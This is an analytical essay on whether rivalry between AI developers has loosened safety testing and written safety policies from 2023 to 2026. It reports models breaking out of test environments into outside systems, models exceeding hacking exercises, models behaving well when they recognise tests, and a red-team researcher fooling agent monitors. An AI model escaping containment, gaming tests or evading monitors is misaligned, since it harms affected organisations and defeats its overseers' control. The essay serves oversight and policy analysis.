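Outside testing has grown a great deal over the same period. More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4, and OpenAI doubled the number for GPT-4o. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published what they found. This cooperation is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents they were using internally. METR also tested GPT-5.6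 Sol before OpenAI released it in stages at the government's request.

Outside evaluators have also gained deeper access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. With modest effort, the researcher managed to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for serious misbehaviour. But the software would have caught the plan almost at once if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the trick would be very hard for current models because they do their planning in writing. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.

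Cooperating with outside reviewers takes staff time and lets them see work that could help a rival. If the race had reduced every form of caution, companies would not have volunteered for it. But the cooperation has limits, as Anthropic showed when it made redactions to METR's assessment of its research.

Companies also publish more. The system card for Claude 4 in May 2025 ran to 120 pages, and Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186. Length can hide weak tests, but the extra detail has exposed real failures that a shorter report might have left out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the longer document, describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and after finding it raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological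 weapons.

### When models pass the tests

A test for a dangerous ability is most useful when the model fails. If a model can't complete a fairly easy version of a dangerous task, its developer can be confident that it can't complete a hard one. Passing the easy version removes that assurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Experts think there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with this ability would pass a test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the estimated chance drops from 20% to about 1.5%. Some years later, general ability has risen so much that even a model without the dangerous skill passes 90% of the time. If the model now passes, the estimate moves from 20% to about 21%, so the developer learns almost nothing from running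 the same test with the same care.

Evaluators call a test saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement. Developers can replace it with a harder one, but harder tests take longer to write and run, and fewer people are qualified to grade them. Developers therefore need more testing time to learn as much about a model as they did before. Automation saves some of that time, mainly on tasks that a computer can grade.

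By 2026, models had saturated some of the most important tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure further gains. That August, Anthropic again rated the risk that its models will dangerously speed up AI research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. It also raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

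Tests for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, have another weakness. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them. METR raised this problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The problem also limited what Apollo could learn about the same model.

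As tests have weakened, Anthropic has come to rely more on argument. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the flaws Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that a severe flaw affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

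In October 2026, METR published an outside review of this reasoning, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but more because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

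Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that the company later promised to evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so the veto power seems to have done little to soften a fairly harsh assessment.

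If the risk is low mainly because models lack ability, each more capable model makes it less safe to assume that the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published two weeks later, made a similar point using much more private data. The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed its threshold may follow its policy in good faith and still act too late.

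Both reviews fit the idea that relative caution has fallen, because Anthropic's ability to detect danger has not kept up with the danger. They are weaker evidence that competition is responsible, because a monopolist's tests would saturate too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Competition matters here mostly because it gives the same researchers less time to invent better tests between one model and the next.

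### Danger before release

Even a perfect test just before release would not protect against the dangers a powerful AI model poses earlier. Developers borrowed the idea of testing before release from ordinary products such as cars, which can't hurt buyers until they are sold. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why powerful AI is different. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it in secret, and a model with unintended aims could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while its developer is still training it or using it in-house.

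AI companies often use a model internally well before they release it to the public, a practice called internal deployment. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that unreleased models already write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. For that kind of work, the test that matters is the one before internal use. METR recommended in 2025 that developers test for dangerous abilities at least before staff start using a model widely. Anthropic now has a review process for this stage. But according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the framework the company wrote to comply with new laws contains no binding rules on internal deployment, and Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility.

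AI models can be dangerous even before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

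Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which that search had missed, while gathering transcripts to show METR. It then searched about 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found no other case as serious.

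External testers can also cause accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, as was the institute's normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

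In all these tests the models ran without some of the safeguards that public versions have. In October, Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely* that two GovAI researchers had criticised this practice at a briefing. One of them, Alan Chan, said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that running them with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one. He also doubted that the tests published before a release represent the conditions in which the companies actually use their models.

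Developers have to test models with safeguards off to learn what the models could do if those safeguards failed. They cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every hacking task. If developers were careless, it was in running these models behind a weak barrier and not watching them closely. OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring it uses for public versions.

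There is some evidence that rivalry contributed to the OpenAI case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic". Early tests had reportedly shown a lack of safeguards to block plans for getting around a test's limits, and someone had warned that a hacking incident could follow.

*Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, an essay that relays this reporting, adds that OpenAI's staff were reportedly "unsurprised" by the break-in. The account is second-hand and concerns training more than testing, but it is the closest the 2026 record comes to a case in which competition with a named rival led a developer to continue after a test went badly.

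A long wait before release is a precaution against risks such as misuse by customers, but during that wait the company may be using the model every day to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back from the public does little good if the company goes on developing and using it internally.

In November 2026, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a fixed testing period before internal use. It would work as follows:

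1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact model.
2. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime. A ban on training would give it a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testers.
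4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The waiting period would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. It might have to grow longer over time, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Anthropic has committed to a similar 14-day wait.

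Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants developers to use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. Millions of users would find problems that a small team of testers would miss, but they would also be exposed to any danger the team had not yet found.

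A fixed period protects testers from the pressure that OpenAI's staff described in 2024, because the developer can't shorten it to meet a launch date. But it sets the developer back more than a product delay would, because it slows the research that leads to the next model. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, a model that is 10 days older has a time horizon about 6% shorter, and one that is 90 days older has a horizon about 43% shorter. If only one company waited 90 days, it would be doing its research with much weaker models than its rivals. In annawang's version, a legislature sets the period, so every developer would face the same delay.

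## Did companies loosen their written safety policies because of rivals?

The answer is partly yes, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written that their safety measures may depend on what their rivals do. But the companies also loosened their policies in other ways, and for most of those changes they gave reasons unrelated to competition. They also made some rules stricter.

Anthropic has left the fullest record. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

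### A promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and each level required its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic made an unusually strong promise that if it became able to build a model before the required safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay release until they were. The promise applied whatever other developers did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development threatened catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

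This promise was easier to make in 2023 than later, because Anthropic's models were still far from most of the thresholds. It also included safeguards for the fourth level and above, which the company had left largely undefined, hoping to work them out when it knew more.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly and improved their methods.

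That is a sensible reason, but AI was improving quickly. By Greenblatt's estimate, time horizons were doubling about every 185 days in 2024. At that rate, they would grow by about 40% in three months and double in six. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, they would more than triple in six months. A large increase in the computing power behind a model also triggered an assessment, which limited the danger of a long gap. Anthropic could have kept the three-month schedule and slowed its training to give the testers time, which a developer without rivals would have found much easier to accept. Anthropic did not discuss that option in the change log.

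The October 2024 revision also included Anthropic's first clause about competitors, in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the United States government to regulate.

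Anthropic next loosened its security standard for the third level. The standard had never required protection against model theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened this exemption to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the third level's safeguards.

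Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it would have taken effect, which looks bad. Its stated reason for the change would hold even for a company without competitors. But if Anthropic had kept the old standard and could not meet it, it would have had to either delay Opus 4 or break its promise, and a delay does more damage when rivals are close.

### The February 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

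Anthropic's own plans differed most from its recommendations for the industry on AI that can automate AI research. It planned to record all of its critical development work and use AI to search the records for trouble, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry was that developers should be able to argue strongly that neither a major state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

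Anthropic gave different reasons for this in different places. In the policy itself, it described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept those words in the July 2026 version.

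In its announcement, Anthropic put more weight on three other problems. Its test results were ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. The requirements at the higher levels were also very hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

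Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Purnell's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals*, described the change as a loosening of Anthropic's central safety policy.

Kaplan's remark is the best evidence that race pressure changed a written promise. The policy text also supports this, but only with a forecast of how rivals might behave. A forecast can be enough, because developers can feel race pressure when they expect rivals to be reckless, even if no rival has been yet.

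The other reasons are harder to separate from competition than they seem. A company without rivals could wait until an impossible requirement became possible to meet, as Anthropic had promised to do in 2023. Anthropic did not discuss waiting in its announcement. It considered one alternative to the rewrite, defining the higher levels so weakly that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

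Ambiguous test results would be a problem even for a company without rivals, but the speed of new releases also matters. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company willing to delay its next model until the trial finished would have had results about its newest model.

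### Three scenarios involving rivals

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic promises to do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic counts as **in the lead** if it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Delaying reduces that lead, so if Anthropic were four months ahead and its rivals kept working, it could wait about four months before the promise lapsed. This is very close to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

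If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their level of protection and to delay until it can. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make it, the chance that all five could would be only 33%.

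If a rival's safeguard is much better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at the same cost as the rival or less, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so, but it does not have to delay anything. This makes the "race to the top" a rule, but the rule doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the rival.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, the situation that pessimists about competition have long worried about. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other cases, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

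The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead when it decides that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, whereas the chief executive and one other officer can approve an ordinary risk report.

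### Was the old policy binding?

Some critics felt misled by the rewrite, because Anthropic employees had described the old policy as a real constraint. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the old policy, published the essay "RSPs are pauses done right". Readers could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving his own views, not the company's. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

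He is right about the text, since the 2024 footnote is a plain warning. But a footnote is less prominent than a headline promise, and employees who spoke in public rarely began with the warning.

GovAI narrowly supported Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy because it thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. This is a fair defence, but it implies that the original promise would have failed when it was needed. That promise had been one of the main pieces of evidence that a careful company could bind itself even if its rivals did not.

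In exchange, Anthropic mostly offered information. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic wrote that they should force the company to do work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

At least one goal has worked as Anthropic intended. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal system at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to try. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic chose the goal, graded the result itself, and can change the roadmap.

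### Redrawing the line for AI research

Since February 2026 Anthropic has twice redefined the threshold for automating AI research, on which the strictest parts of its policy depend. At first, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed this so that the threshold was met if either Anthropic's models could do the work of all the company's researchers and research engineers for no more than five times the cost, or AI progress was running at double the rate the company would expect without much help from AI.

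In July Anthropic made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate that the company saw before AI contributed much. In an invented example, effective computing power, which combines more chips with better methods, once grew ninefold a year at its fastest without help from AI. Without AI, growth would since have slowed to fourfold a year, but with AI it is sixteenfold. AI has therefore doubled the rate, because one year now brings what would have been two years' growth (four times four). The April definition would count the threshold as met if the trend could lead to still faster progress. Under the July definition, growth would also have to reach 81-fold a year (nine times nine).

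Anthropic's reason for the change was that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its present pace. The argument is sound, but Anthropic made the change just as it was getting close to the threshold. METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it as of 15 July, a week after the change.

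*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that private figures from Anthropic imply progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Although this is close to the threshold of 2, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

Anthropic may have been redrawing the threshold to avoid meeting it, but it soon stopped doing so. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It could have waited for firmer evidence, since it thought, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. But Zinner found no announcement outside the securities filing two days later, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts that would help outsiders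 judge the decision.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's promises about competitors now apply. They concern a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have, and the company did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them. Even if the promises do apply, Anthropic has to delay because it is ahead only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close.

Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November. In its October roadmap, Anthropic planned to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

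The table labels the main changes in each version. "Looser" means Anthropic promised less than before, "tighter" means it promised more, and "neutral" covers clarifications and changes that were looser in some ways and tighter in others.

| Version | Change | Code | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months, not three | Looser | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing |
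| 2.0 | An early ability to copy itself and survive prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Looser | The ability does not need stricter safeguards at that level |
| 2.0 | Basic security no longer covers large-scale attacks or copying a model through its answers | Looser | Models at that level are not yet dangerous |
| 2.0 | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Looser | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
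| 2.0 | A general case for safety replaces fixed tests and margins | Neutral | Fixed tests can miss dangers or be too strict |
| 2.0 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun safety testing |
| 2.0 | New internal reports, with outside expert advice | Tighter | Decision makers need a fuller picture |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Unnecessary complexity |
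| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clarifies when stronger safeguards are needed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out more insiders | Looser | They hardly change the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Looser | Collective action problem |
| 3.0 | Public risk reports, goals and some outside review | Tighter | Transparency and accountability |
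| 3.1, April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold | Neutral | Closer to the original intent |
| 3.1 | Says that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Neutral | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside review and must approve reviewers | Tighter | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Neutral | Closer to the real threat |
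| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold becomes harder to meet | Looser | Should detect the start of self-improvement |
| 3.4 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not all regular staff | Looser | Sensitive information in a growing company |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter | Already its practice |
| 3.4 | Reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Neutral | Allows more thorough reports |

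Nine of the changes loosened Anthropic's policy, six tightened it and five did neither. Anthropic mentioned rivals in its reasons for only two of the nine, but one of those two ended its promise to pause, and that change matters more than most of the other eight combined.

### What the other companies changed

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind argued that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them. It called these precautions recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic's later split between company plans and industry recommendations follows much the same logic.

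In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

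OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change. OpenAI can use the clause only after another company releases something dangerous, and it has to tell the public. Anthropic removed its general promise without waiting for a rival to do anything.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, counts a model as risky if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the classification depends partly on what competitors have released. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, Meta's model is no longer unique. One company's careless release can therefore loosen Meta's standard without any change to the text. In April 2026 Meta published a new version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control over AI to the dangers it covers.

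xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future systems. The final version, that August, covered its current models and set numerical limits, but some of the limits were weak. One allowed xAI to release a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

| Company and date | Change | Code | Stated reason |
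|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption may depend on other developers | Looser | Some precautions work only if all take them |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adds deceptive AI and recommended security levels | Tighter | New research on the risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust requirements after a rival's risky release | Looser | The level of danger would have changed |
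| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Looser | Other policies deal with it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adds new areas of research, such as models that hide their abilities | Tighter | Preparing for new dangers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Covers current models and sets numerical limits | Tighter | Completes the draft |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and reviews of some internal uses | Tighter | New research on the risks |
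| Meta, April 2026 | Adds loss of control | Tighter | More capable models |

The two tables together list twelve changes that loosened a policy and eleven that tightened one. The companies mentioned rivals in their reasons for four of the changes, all of which loosened a policy. A simple count can mislead, though, because a promise to pause could burden a company far more than a new risk category, which has little effect until a model reaches it.

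These four clauses appeared within sixteen months. That timing fits the "vicious cycle" the Center for AI Safety describes, in which one company's loosening encourages another's. But the companies did not cite one another's clauses, and each may have noticed the same problem independently as its models approached the thresholds. Either way, if one developer now lowers its safeguards, several others have a written reason to lower theirs.

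### Did the race to the top work?

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it judged that the policy had succeeded in two ways. The policy had pushed the company to build better safeguards, such as programs that block questions about biological weapons, and these had proved affordable. It had also encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

The first claim is plausible, because the policy made those safeguards a condition of releasing Opus 4. The second is harder to check. About five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. Meta's and xAI's first versions appeared around the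 deadline for that promise.

Anthropic also acknowledged that part of its plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, which would end the race. But the evidence was usually too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the federal government had begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth. The policy therefore left Anthropic with obligations that its rivals did not share.

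Amodei still defended the race to the top in November 2026 and described how it works in recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also acknowledged that this approach works best for a company in the lead, even though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

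The need to recruit can explain why safety frameworks spread, since job candidates can see whether a company has one. It is less able to stop companies from adding clauses about competitors, because few candidates will read them.

### Laws as a floor

Governments have since made some of this compulsory, so a company can no longer respond to competition by abandoning its framework altogether.

| Law | Who and when | Main requirements | Largest fine |
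|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, since January 2026 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and follow it; explain major changes within 30 days; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers, from January 2027 | A similar framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
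| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general models; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code also give regulators a framework and a report on each model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes each change with its reasons and the new version still covers the required topics. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the state removed the ban from the final version.

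The European code goes further by requiring companies that sign it to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. But each company sets its own criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to comply with the act.

Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a Californian fine of $1 million would hardly affect a decision about a release. But a European fine of 3% of annual revenue could cost it around $2 billion at that rate.

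SB 53 may also have made companies warier of strong promises. Breaking a voluntary promise damages a company's reputation, but breaking one that is in the framework the law requires is also illegal. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason for the rewrite, but the law would have given any developer, even one without competitors, an incentive to promise less.

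### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies on safety. The panel's overall grades rose between December 2024 and December 2025.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
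| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The institute has little reason to flatter the industry, so companies probably did improve in some way. But the grades cover much more than written policies, the institute changed its criteria between editions, and the panel relies heavily on what companies publish. A company can therefore earn a better grade by disclosing more, even if it weakens its promises. In both 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All three editions came out before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

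SaferAI, a French nonprofit, focuses more narrowly on how companies manage risk, and it judged their policies more harshly. It cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision, mainly because Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones. On a new scale in July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety but scored only two points higher than OpenAI, its main rival. Seven months later, Anthropic dropped the promise on which much of that reputation rested.

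## What the departures of safety staff show

Employees can see how much their company spends on safety and which objections its leaders overrule, which outsiders rarely learn from published policies. Several employees have quit since 2024 and explained why. Their accounts are good evidence that OpenAI gave an important safety team far less computing power than the public had reason to expect. They are weaker evidence that competition made developers less careful, because many who left gave other reasons. The most widely read resignation of 2026 came from someone who said he had not seen his employer compromise on safety.

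### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Both announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its remaining 25 or so members other jobs.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever, by contrast, wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

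Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that. Leaders also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2% in April 2026, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

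OpenAI never defined the promise clearly. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI might not yet have broken its promise in May 2024, since most of the computing power would have been due in the year to July 2027. But few people who read the announcement would have expected that schedule, and OpenAI disbanded the team before its first year was over. The promise was also getting easier to keep, because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled since then, a fifth of the old amount would have been less than 7% of the new one.

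The safety team's shortage of computing power is some of the most direct evidence of reduced caution at any developer, since a company can't use the same computing power for both safety research and products. It is less clear that competition caused the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If that is right, the power struggle can't fully explain the shortage, and demand from product teams becomes a more likely cause.

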